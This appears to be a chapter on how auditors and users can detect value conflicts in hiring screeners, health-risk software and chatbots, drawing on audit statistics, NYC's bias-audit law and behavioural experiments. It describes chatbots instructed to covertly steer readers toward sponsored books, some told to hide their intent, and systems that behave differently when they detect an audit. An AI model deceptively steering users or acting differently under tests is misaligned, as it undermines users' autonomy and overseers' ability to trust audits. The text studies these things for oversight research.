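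## What audits and general knowledge can reveal from outside

Even if a vendor refuses to answer questions, people can learn about its screener by comparing the résumés that go in with the names that come out. An audit is a systematic test of this kind by someone other than the ordinary user. Hallie could learn little from her own shortlist, because many value conflicts show up only across large numbers of applicants.

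### Why one shortlist is not enough

Suppose a screener passes 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of equally qualified women. Small samples often show gaps by luck, so researchers usually want a test that raises a false alarm only 5 per cent of the time and catches a real gap 80 per cent of the time. The number of applicants they need from each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

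The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent. With pass rates of 0.6 and 0.4, n is 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04, so they need about 95 men and 95 women.

Hallie's screener is much stricter and passes only 15 of 250 applicants. If 125 men and 125 women apply and men are still one and a half times as likely to get through, the pass rates are 7.2 per cent for men and 4.8 per cent for women. The formula then gives about 1,530 applicants from each group, which is roughly the number that a dozen vacancies like hers would attract.

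Hallie's shortlist would typically have nine men and six women. A screener that ignored sex would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 60 per cent of the time. Hallie has not opened the rejected files, so she may not know how many women applied. If 150 men and 100 women applied, a nine-to-six split would be exactly proportional.

Even the total exclusion of a group can be invisible. Suppose 25 of the 250 applicants have career breaks and the screener rejects them all. A random list of 15 applicants would also leave out all 25 about one time in five.

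### How an outside audit works

The most direct method is the paired test that Arcuschin and colleagues used on language models. Because the two résumés in a pair differ in only one detail, an auditor needs far fewer résumés. If six pairs get different results and the version with the career break loses every time, the cause is probably not luck, which would produce a result this one-sided only about 3 per cent of the time.

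Paired tests work best for traits that are easy to change. In a 2020 article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus describe a test with two patient profiles that differ only in whether the name is common among Chinese Americans or African Americans. If the recommended treatments match, the name made no difference. But ethnicity also affects where people live, study and work, and changing a name doesn't capture all of those effects, so such tests can understate discrimination.

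Auditors can also compare results for real applicants. A common measure is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The rule is unreliable for small numbers. If equal numbers of men and women applied, Hallie's nine-to-six shortlist has a ratio of 0.67, which a fair screener would often produce by chance.

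Neither method shows whether the algorithm predicts the right thing. For that, auditors have to compare the target variable with what it stands for.

### Health costs in place of health needs

The best-known comparison of this sort comes from American health care. Many hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose which patients to enrol. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year.

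Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) but did not name its seller. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the seller was Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group.

The researchers had a large hospital's records on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They could see the insurance data that went into the software, the risk scores that came out, and each patient's later diagnoses, test results and costs. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3 per cent of scores for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45 per cent.

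Although the software did not use race, Black patients at the cut-off for automatic selection had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same scores. To estimate the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

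The cause was the target variable, which was the cost of each patient's care the following year. The software predicted this about equally well for both groups. In the top 5 per cent of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate cost forecast made Black patients look healthier than they were. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons for the lower costs, such as trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

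This is a value conflict for a doctor who wants to help the sickest patients, but a finance manager who wants to prevent the largest bills might not object, and saving money was one of the programme's aims. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable measure.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, each with a different target. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model scored highest.

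| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models did reasonably well on every measure, but the choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients.

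The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country after the researchers contacted it. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. Changing the target to a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost, with the same input data and training method, cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

The doctors had corrected very little of this. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who joined the programme. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 per cent, and the difference could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have produced 26.9 per cent. Administrative rules also affected who joined, so the doctors were not responsible for the whole gap.

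### What made the finding possible

Obermeyer and colleagues knew the target variable, had the inputs and scores, and could follow what happened to the patients. They consider this unusual, because most researchers have to study commercial algorithms without knowing what the developers trained them to predict.

The researchers got their evidence through a hospital that used the software, and had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished their analysis. An organisation that buys an algorithm may therefore already have the records needed to detect a value conflict, even if no individual doctor or manager could see it.

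Hallie's company is in a weaker position than the hospital, which had medical records for patients who never joined the programme. An employer doesn't know how well the people it rejected would have worked. The company could check whether hires who stay two years also get good ratings from their supervisors, but Obermeyer and colleagues warn that such ratings can be biased too. To learn about applicants the screener rejected, the company would have to interview and hire some of them.

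An audit does not always need a large sample. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that was tested on the choice between health costs and health needs, using records from only 1,024 patients. But the method still requires someone to think of a second measure to compare with the first.

### The limits of testing without internal access

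Researchers disagree about how much an auditor can learn from black-box access, which means submitting inputs and reading outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors also need white-box access to the model's weights and internal activity, and "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and the developer's test results.

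The basic objection to outside audits is that nobody can try every input. Even a résumé with only 20 yes-or-no features would have more than a million possible combinations. Auditors have to choose which ones to try, so their results depend on what they thought to test. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the system to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

Black-box tests can show that a problem exists, but they are much weaker evidence that none does. Suppose an auditor changes the sex on 300 randomly chosen résumés and the decision never changes. The auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that sex affects fewer than about 1 per cent of decisions on résumés like those, and still doesn't know whether career breaks affect them. Casper and colleagues argue that internal access could provide stronger reassurance. If a chatbot's internal activity contained no trace of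 whether a user was conservative or liberal, auditors would have good reason to think it did not tailor its answers to the user's politics.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that any audit needs at least black-box access. The same training data or method can produce many different models, so an auditor who sees only the data and method cannot tell how the finished system behaves. Black-box tests examine the system people use. They also protect trade secrets, cost less, and still work after the developer redesigns the model.

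The results of such tests may not match the system's behaviour in practice, although Cen and Alur say they are guaranteed to. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them, and a vendor could similarly treat an auditor's account differently from a customer's. Auditors can reduce this risk by testing unannounced through an ordinary customer's account.

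The two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot reveal developers' intentions, and that auditors often need more than these tests. In one of their examples, Facebook gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes when it ranked posts around 2017. The company's researchers later found that posts drawing angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Someone who had read the formula earlier might have questioned the weight on emoji reactions immediately.

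Documents would help auditors find conflicts over the target variable more than model weights would. Even internal access did not always help auditors of language models. Casper and colleagues suggest ways to protect secrets during deeper audits, such as having auditors work at the developer's offices under confidentiality agreements. They compare this with nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors.

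### New York City's bias audits

New York City was the first place in the United States to require audits of hiring software. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

The audit must report selection rates or scores, and impact ratios, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no passing mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. It also doesn't require tests for age, disability, or features such as career breaks.

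Few employers have published audits. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits up to early November 2024, covering about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report found that more than 98 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants. Companies without published audits did not necessarily break the law, because it doesn't cover all such software and some companies may not hire in the city.

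Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law or is exempt, as Wright and colleagues point out in *Null Compliance* (2024). According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers also say that a bad audit could help rejected applicants sue, so a company's lawyers may advise that ignoring the law is less risky than complying.

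Published audit results are hard to interpret because employers with worse results may have kept them private. Wright and colleagues found 13 audit reports containing 386 impact ratios, 96 per cent of which were above 0.8.

Missing data can also hide a gap. Suppose 50 of 100 men advance and 40 of the 80 women who state their sex advance, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If another 40 women leave the question blank and only four of them advance, the true rate for women is 44 out of 120 and the ratio is 0.73. Auditors are not allowed to fill in the blanks by guessing from names. Gerchick and colleagues conclude that many tools could fail the four-fifths rule once missing data are taken into account.

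The law requires enough data for "statistically significant" results but does not define the term. Cen and Alur compare the auditor's starting assumption to a legal presumption. If auditors presume that a tool is fair until the data prove otherwise, a small sample protects the vendor, but if they presume that it is unfair, the vendor needs a large sample to show that it is fair.

The New York State Comptroller published the latest official review of the city's enforcement in December 2025, covering July 2023 to June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that city officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations at the same companies. The city agency responsible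 has since promised improvements. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm alert from November, describes the agency as better funded and more aggressive under a new commissioner, though this applies to its work in general.

Even a well-enforced audit can mislead if it uses the wrong measure. In the hospital study, Black patients made up about 12 per cent of the sample and 17.7 per cent of those the software selected automatically, so it selected them at about 1.6 times the rate of White patients. An auditor who looked only at impact ratios would have concluded that the software was biased against White patients. Researchers found the bias against Black patients only when they compared equally ill patients.

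If Hallie worked in New York, she could learn from her company's audit how men and women fared. The audit might combine data from many employers, so it would not necessarily describe her vacancy, and it would not show what the screener predicts.

### What general knowledge can and cannot do

Karlan proposes two remedies that don't require seeing inside the algorithm. The first is to teach users how such systems tend to behave, which he calls second-order knowledge. Hallie could understand that most algorithms learn from biased data without taking a course in machine learning. Karlan thinks she would have decided differently if she had known about the record of résumé screeners. Georgia might have searched more widely if she had known that outsiders can manipulate search results.

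He accepts that this knowledge cannot verify that a particular algorithm matches its user's values. Like any general warning about biased screeners, it would make Hallie more suspicious of every screener but wouldn't help her tell them apart. It can also be out of date, since the bias that Karvonen and Marks found in language models was the opposite of the one in Karlan's résumé studies.

Knowledge is more useful when it helps people decide what to test. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that doctors using the hospital software may not have realised that a Black patient's low score could reflect years of too little treatment. A doctor who knew about unequal access to care could have worked this out only if someone had also told her that the score predicted costs.

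Hallie could check her suspicion with a small audit, opening 30 of the 235 rejected résumés at random. If the screener turned down 20 people she would have liked to interview, she has about a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, and would find two or three on average. Finding them alone would not prove a value conflict, since any list of fifteen leaves out some good people. But if most of those she found had career breaks, she could run a paired test by resubmitting some résumés without the breaks, if the vendor's contract allows it.

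### When to do without the algorithm

Karlan's other remedy is abstention, or not using opaque algorithms. He recommends it where an algorithm adds little. Georgia is making a decision that will shape the rest of her life, so she has no good reason to settle it with a quick search when she could talk to friends and family.

In other cases, not using the tool would be worse than using it. Dahlia has no other evidence of what her patient wants, so without the program she would have to guess. Karlan also argues that authenticity can matter less than other things. If software stops a car from hitting a pedestrian, it does not matter whether the driver's decision was authentic.

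The case for abstaining also depends on what would replace the algorithm. If Hallie gave up the screener, she might rely on the assistant who prefers the "right kind of people". She could read all 250 résumés herself, but at four minutes each that would take almost 17 hours, and her own habits might be biased too.

Karlan treats abstention as practically impossible for large companies that already use software for initial screening. This may be too pessimistic for a single vacancy. Hallie could draw 60 résumés at random and read them in four hours, which would give every applicant the same chance of being read. If a fifth of all applicants would do the job well, the 60 would include about 12 of them, enough to fill six interviews. She would probably miss the best applicant, so a lottery would be better suited to a job that many people can do than to one that needs a rare skill.

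Karlan also describes a middle course, in which a doctor uses an opaque program to suggest diagnoses and then runs her own tests. This works because the tests can show that a suggestion was wrong, and the doctor can still consider illnesses the program left out. Hallie's interviews can reveal the screener's mistakes only about people it let through. To use the screener as the doctor uses the program, Hallie would have to treat its ranking as a suggested reading order and keep the other 235 files available to consult.

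## Whether people notice conflicts in practice

Hallie could open 30 rejected résumés, or resubmit one without its career break, but she would probably do so only if she already suspected the screener. Researchers have tested how people respond to slanted advice from software and, in some cases, whether they notice the slant.

### Three ways to miss a conflict

Hallie might miss a value conflict because her screen would look the same if the screener were fair. She might also have the information but not understand it. For example, she might read "predicted tenure" above a column of scores without realising that it counted against new parents. Or she might have good reason for doubt but want stronger evidence before she delayed filling a vacancy.

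Langer and colleagues analyse the detection of unfair outputs in terms of sensitivity and response bias, which is how readily people object, as measured by the criterion c. Missing and misunderstood information both lower sensitivity, so low sensitivity alone does not show which is the cause. An experimenter could find out by changing one thing at a time. If Hallie does better after someone explains "predicted tenure", she had misunderstood it. If she does better only after seeing the rejected résumés, she had lacked information. If she flags more shortlists, including fair ones, after her boss promises not to blame her for delays, she had been reluctant to object.

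Even clear information may not be enough for people to notice a conflict. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, points out that poor attention, motivation or training can stop people from noticing the cues they need.

### Biased advice in a hiring experiment

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, ran an experiment that closely resembles Hallie's situation. Their results cover 528 people in the United States and 1,526 screening decisions. In each decision, a participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified. Two of these were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers excluded the 345 decisions in which a participant chose him. All the candidates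 were men, and their names and club memberships signalled their race.

Anyone who chose three of the four good candidates had to take two from one group and one from the other. Wilson and colleagues measured which group got the majority.

Each participant first chose without AI and then made three more choices with simulated AI recommendations. One set of recommendations was neutral, one moderately biased and one severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked similar résumés. In the severe version, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table shows the results for high-status jobs, such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner.

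| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often people favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

People reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the severe bias only slightly. The pattern was similar for low-status jobs such as housekeeper, where the share favouring White candidates rose to 85 per cent when severe bias favoured them and fell to 14 per cent when it went against them.

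Some participants took an implicit association test before they saw any résumés. In this test, people sort words and pictures as fast as they can, and their speed indicates how closely they associate, say, White people with high status. Taking the test first raised the selection of candidates who did not fit the job's stereotype by up to 13 per cent. The evidence is weak, because although the overall pattern was statistically significant, none of the comparisons between particular groups was. Participants' scores also did not predict their choices, so the effect may have come simply from thinking about stereotypes.

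The test also seems to have pushed people in one direction regardless of what the AI recommended. That would help against software with a familiar prejudice, but it could make decisions more biased when people use language models like those Karvonen and Marks studied, which favoured women and Black applicants.

Biased AI recommendations influenced even participants who thought poorly of them. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, participants who called its recommendations poor were still 44.6 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates than they were without AI. Among participants who said the recommendations had not been important to them, severe bias that matched common stereotypes changed choices by only 4 points on average, but severe bias against those stereotypes changed them by 49.3 points. Wilson and colleagues suspect that people find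 bias that matches stereotypes easier to spot because it is familiar. Some participants may also have noticed both kinds and willingly followed the one that favoured disadvantaged groups. These comparisons were exploratory, so later studies would need to confirm them.

### What following biased advice does not show

Wilson and colleagues conclude that biased AI limits people's autonomy because it influences them in ways they don't see. But the questions they describe asking participants were about the quality and importance of the recommendations, and the answers don't show whether anyone noticed a racial pattern.

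Participants had little chance to notice a value conflict. Each saw a single severely biased set of recommendations, which named two of the four good candidates. An AI that picked two of the four at random would choose both from the same group a third of the time. Even someone looking for racial bias could not have learned much from one list, for the same reason that Hallie can learn little from one shortlist. The main obstacle in this experiment was therefore probably a lack of information.

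The experiment also does not show that the advice conflicted with anyone's values. Without AI, participants as a group chose White and non-White candidates about equally often. This could be because each person cared about equal treatment, because their preferences cancelled out, or because they chose almost at random among four equally good résumés. Since following the AI never meant choosing a worse candidate over a better one, a participant who cared only about competence could have followed every recommendation without going against their values, like the version of Hallie who shares her assistant's priorities.

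Noticing a conflict sometimes seems to help. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, with German and Turkish candidates, in which people relied less on AI recommendations when they noticed bias in them.

### When people know that the software discriminates

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues removed much of the opacity. They asked 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany which kinds of applicant they preferred, then had them choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. One group had no AI, another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men.

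The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate. They also showed each person the AI's preferences in the same kind of table as their own, so anyone could compare the two line by line. Hallie did not get such a table from her vendor.

The professionals were no less likely to follow the discriminatory AI than the fair one. They did not follow either very closely, picking the applicant the AI clearly preferred only about 55 per cent of the time, but the AI still affected their choices. Professionals without AI somewhat favoured women, those with the fair AI treated men and women about equally, and those with the discriminatory AI favoured men.

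These participants had the information they needed, in a table that was easy to read. Some may have seen a conflict and decided it was not worth acting on, like the Hallie who has doubts but uses the list anyway. The experiment paid them according to how well their chosen applicants performed, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI.

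Others may have had no conflict, since 51 per cent of the professionals had said they preferred male applicants. The generic AI shifted choices towards men, but people's stated preferences affected their choices just as much with AI as without it.

An experiment with education experts gives clearer evidence of a high bar for objecting. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), the experts reviewed identical student work alongside a deliberately wrong score. The researchers told some that an AI had given the score and others that a person had. When the score was too harsh, those told it came from an AI left the mark 22 per cent further from the correct one than those told it came from a person. When the score was too lenient, the stated source made no detectable difference.

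Both groups saw the same work and the same score, so the label must have changed how willing they were to make a correction. Much of the effect came from experts believing the AI was more capable. Rejecting a good applicant is also a harsh judgement, so Hallie might question a rejection less if it came from software than if it came from her assistant. Benk and Miller likewise found, using word puzzles, that a recommendation can change how much evidence people require.

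### Secretly sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked people directly whether they had noticed any bias. In the study, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose one title from a catalogue of about 5,500. The software treated a random fifth of the titles as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

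Some readers used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. Others talked to a chatbot built on one of five leading models from late 2025. In one version, the chatbot described every book neutrally but displayed the sponsored ones first. In the other three, it had instructions to persuade readers to take a sponsored book. One of these included no disclosure, another showed a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and the third also told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

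| What readers used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book once they knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
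| Persuading chatbot that hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Most readers did not notice the persuading chatbot's bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it was promoting. Of all readers, 22.3 per cent reported bias, and 80.1 per cent of the books they named were sponsored. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a reader named as promoted that were sponsored. It averaged 17.9 per cent because readers who reported no bias scored zero.

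The chatbot's text contained clues that it favored sponsored books. It wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on an unsponsored one, and it was far more likely to attach caveats to unsponsored books. Readers were especially likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot played down the alternatives. Hallie's shortlist contains no such clues, but the readers had them and seem either not to have understood them or not to have thought to look for them.

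Some people may also have had a vague suspicion and kept it to themselves. The experiment cannot distinguish this from a failure to notice, because every version of the chatbot promoted some books. Measuring sensitivity and response bias would have required another group that used an impartial chatbot, to see how often people reported bias that was not there.

The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Detection accuracy reached only 35.1 per cent, which is odd because labels beside the books showed which ones were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers saw the labels but did not connect them with the chatbot's arguments. Another explanation is that the survey asked about bias or steering, and some people may not use those words for advertising that a company openly discloses. If so, the score understates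 how much they knew.

### Whether the readers had a value conflict

After choosing, readers could keep their book or take a dollar, and between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book. The researchers then explained the experiment, identified the sponsored titles and let everyone decide again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a chatbot that tried to persuade them. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbot had created real conviction, since most people who had kept their book still wanted it.

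But the share of readers who kept their book had little room to fall. Around two thirds had already given theirs up for a dollar, although the average catalogue price was $7.40, so they could not show displeasure by giving it up again. If 35 in every 100 readers kept their book at first, a 5-point fall means that about one in seven of those 35 changed their minds.

Whether people who kept the book had a value conflict depends on what they cared about. Someone who only wanted an enjoyable novel, and still expects to enjoy this one, has nothing to object to. But readers who wanted impartial advice did not get it, and they may keep the book anyway because returning it would not undo the steering. The small drop is evidence that few people thought they had ended up with a bad book, but it is much weaker evidence of how many minded being steered to it.

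Georgia wanted a representative range of views on law and philosophy, just as the reader wanted impartial advice. Even if she learned about the law schools' payments and still preferred law, her search would have failed to give her that range. Asking her about her final choice afterwards would not reveal this failure.

The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that paid ranking is as powerful as Karlan's case might suggest, since readers who used the search page chose sponsored books at close to the rate expected by chance. But they could browse up to 50 results and needed only one book they liked, whereas Georgia forms her opinion from the articles near the top. The law schools might influence Georgia more by paying for a chatbot. It could describe legal careers at length and add a caveat to every remark about philosophy without writing anything false, and outright invention was rare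 in the book experiment.

### Labels, warnings and disclosure

In 2019, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 15 users of the review website Yelp and used a special tool to reveal the software that filters customers' reviews. A user who does not know that the filter exists would not think to ask what it favours. Once they saw the filter, some users planned to write reviews that it would accept, and others talked of leaving the site.

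In the same year, Aaron Springer and Steve Whittaker tested a program that judged the mood of people's writing. People expected a more transparent version, which gave feedback as they wrote, to work better, but they changed their minds after using it. The feedback distracted them and clashed with their simple ideas about how the program worked. Springer and Whittaker suggested starting with simple feedback that hides possible errors and adding detail later. This may be a good way to teach someone a new tool, but it would delay a user looking for a conflict. Adebayo and colleagues later found a similar problem with explanations, which people often could not use to recognise a faulty program.

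Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) had people write about contested topics with an assistant that suggested how to finish their sentences (*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*). The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Across two experiments with 2,582 participants, people's opinions moved towards the assistant's position, and most did not realise that its suggestions were biased. Warning them about the bias before they wrote, or telling them about it afterwards, did not reduce the shift.

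Other warnings have worked. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that a warning reduced how much people adopted an AI's biases. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) tested a more pointed message on 2,144 Americans. ChatGPT argued against economic beliefs that they held but most academic economists reject. It was less persuasive to participants who had first read that its training data leaned towards the political party they opposed.

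That warning gave people a specific reason to think the chatbot did not share their values, which may be why it worked. But the researchers had instructed ChatGPT to remain truthful and argue for the economists' consensus, so the warning made people more resistant to arguments that were probably sound. In signal detection terms, it lowered their threshold for objecting without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

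Telling people about an AI's values can have a similar effect. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, showed Indian and American participants a chart of a writing assistant's values, based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from an international survey. People who saw a chart let the AI write about 20 per cent less of their essays on average. Showing participants their own values beside the AI's did not reduce reliance further, although it should have made a conflict easier to see.

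Gao and colleagues also found that most of the assistant's suggestions were unrelated to the values in the chart. Participants had apparently become warier of the assistant in general, and they rejected harmless suggestions along with any that conflicted with their values. A chart like this might lead Hallie to rely less on her screener without helping her find the applicants it had treated unfairly.

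### Studies that recorded people's values first

Researchers can show that someone missed a value conflict only if they know what she valued before she used the software. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, came close by recording whether each of their 299 American participants was a Democrat or a Republican. Participants then played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and discussed their plans with a chatbot that was secretly liberal, conservative or neutral.

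Many participants moved towards the chatbot's politics even when these opposed their own. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5 points. Afterwards, 54 per cent of the people who used a biased chatbot said it was probably or definitely biased.

It is unclear whether 54 per cent is a partial success, because Fisher and colleagues did not count false alarms among people with the neutral chatbot. The sensitivity d′ would be about 0.1, little better than chance, if half of that group also suspected bias, and about 1.4 if a tenth did.

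People who recognised the bias changed their budgets about as much as people who did not. Fisher and colleagues caution that they had too few participants to be sure, and that the people who recognised the bias may have differed from the rest in other ways. If the result holds up, noticing a bias does not by itself protect a user's decision from it. A Democrat could also recognise a conservative argument and find it convincing, in which case she may have changed her mind rather than acted against her values.

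Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found more resistance in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*. They asked 336 people how much the United States should spend on defence, then assigned each to one of three chatbots. All three gave the same facts, but one framed them to support higher spending, one to support lower spending, and one neutrally. People tended to move towards a chatbot that appealed to their own values. When the chatbot appealed to opposing values, a third of conservatives and more than half of liberals resisted, and some took a more extreme version of their original position.

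The study was exploratory, covered a single topic and excluded 178 people who did not complete it properly. It still suggests that people can object when software expresses its values in words, but Hallie's screener gives her a list of fifteen names without an argument she could disagree with.

The most detailed measure of values comes from Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. Their 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about what matters to them, such as caring for others or personal achievement. The researchers used the answers to build three AI advisers for each person. For a participant who put caring for others first and was torn between a friend's birthday party and preparing for work, the advisers would reply as follows:

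- The fully aligned adviser recommended the party because going would show that she cared about her friend.
- The adviser aligned only on the decision recommended the party because going would help her reputation.
- The adviser aligned only on reasons recommended staying at home because she could be a better friend if she did not wear herself out.

Across eight dilemmas, people most often wanted to consult the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision. It received 40 per cent of choices, compared with 31 per cent for the adviser that shared both their reasons and their decision, and 29 per cent for the one that shared only their decision. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value a different opinion if it is based on things they care about. But the researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have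 favoured the option labelled as the opposite one.

Participants turned down all three AI advisers in 12 per cent of cases when the AI would only give advice, and in 38 per cent when it would act for them on tasks such as screening job candidates. People with stronger value priorities were more likely to refuse even advice.

The study measured which advisers people preferred, so it does not show whether they noticed every mismatch. When two advisers both recommended the decision that fit a person's values, people showed no clear preference for the one that also shared their reasons. Similarly, Hallie might not mind a screener whose reasons she would reject, as long as she liked the people on its list.
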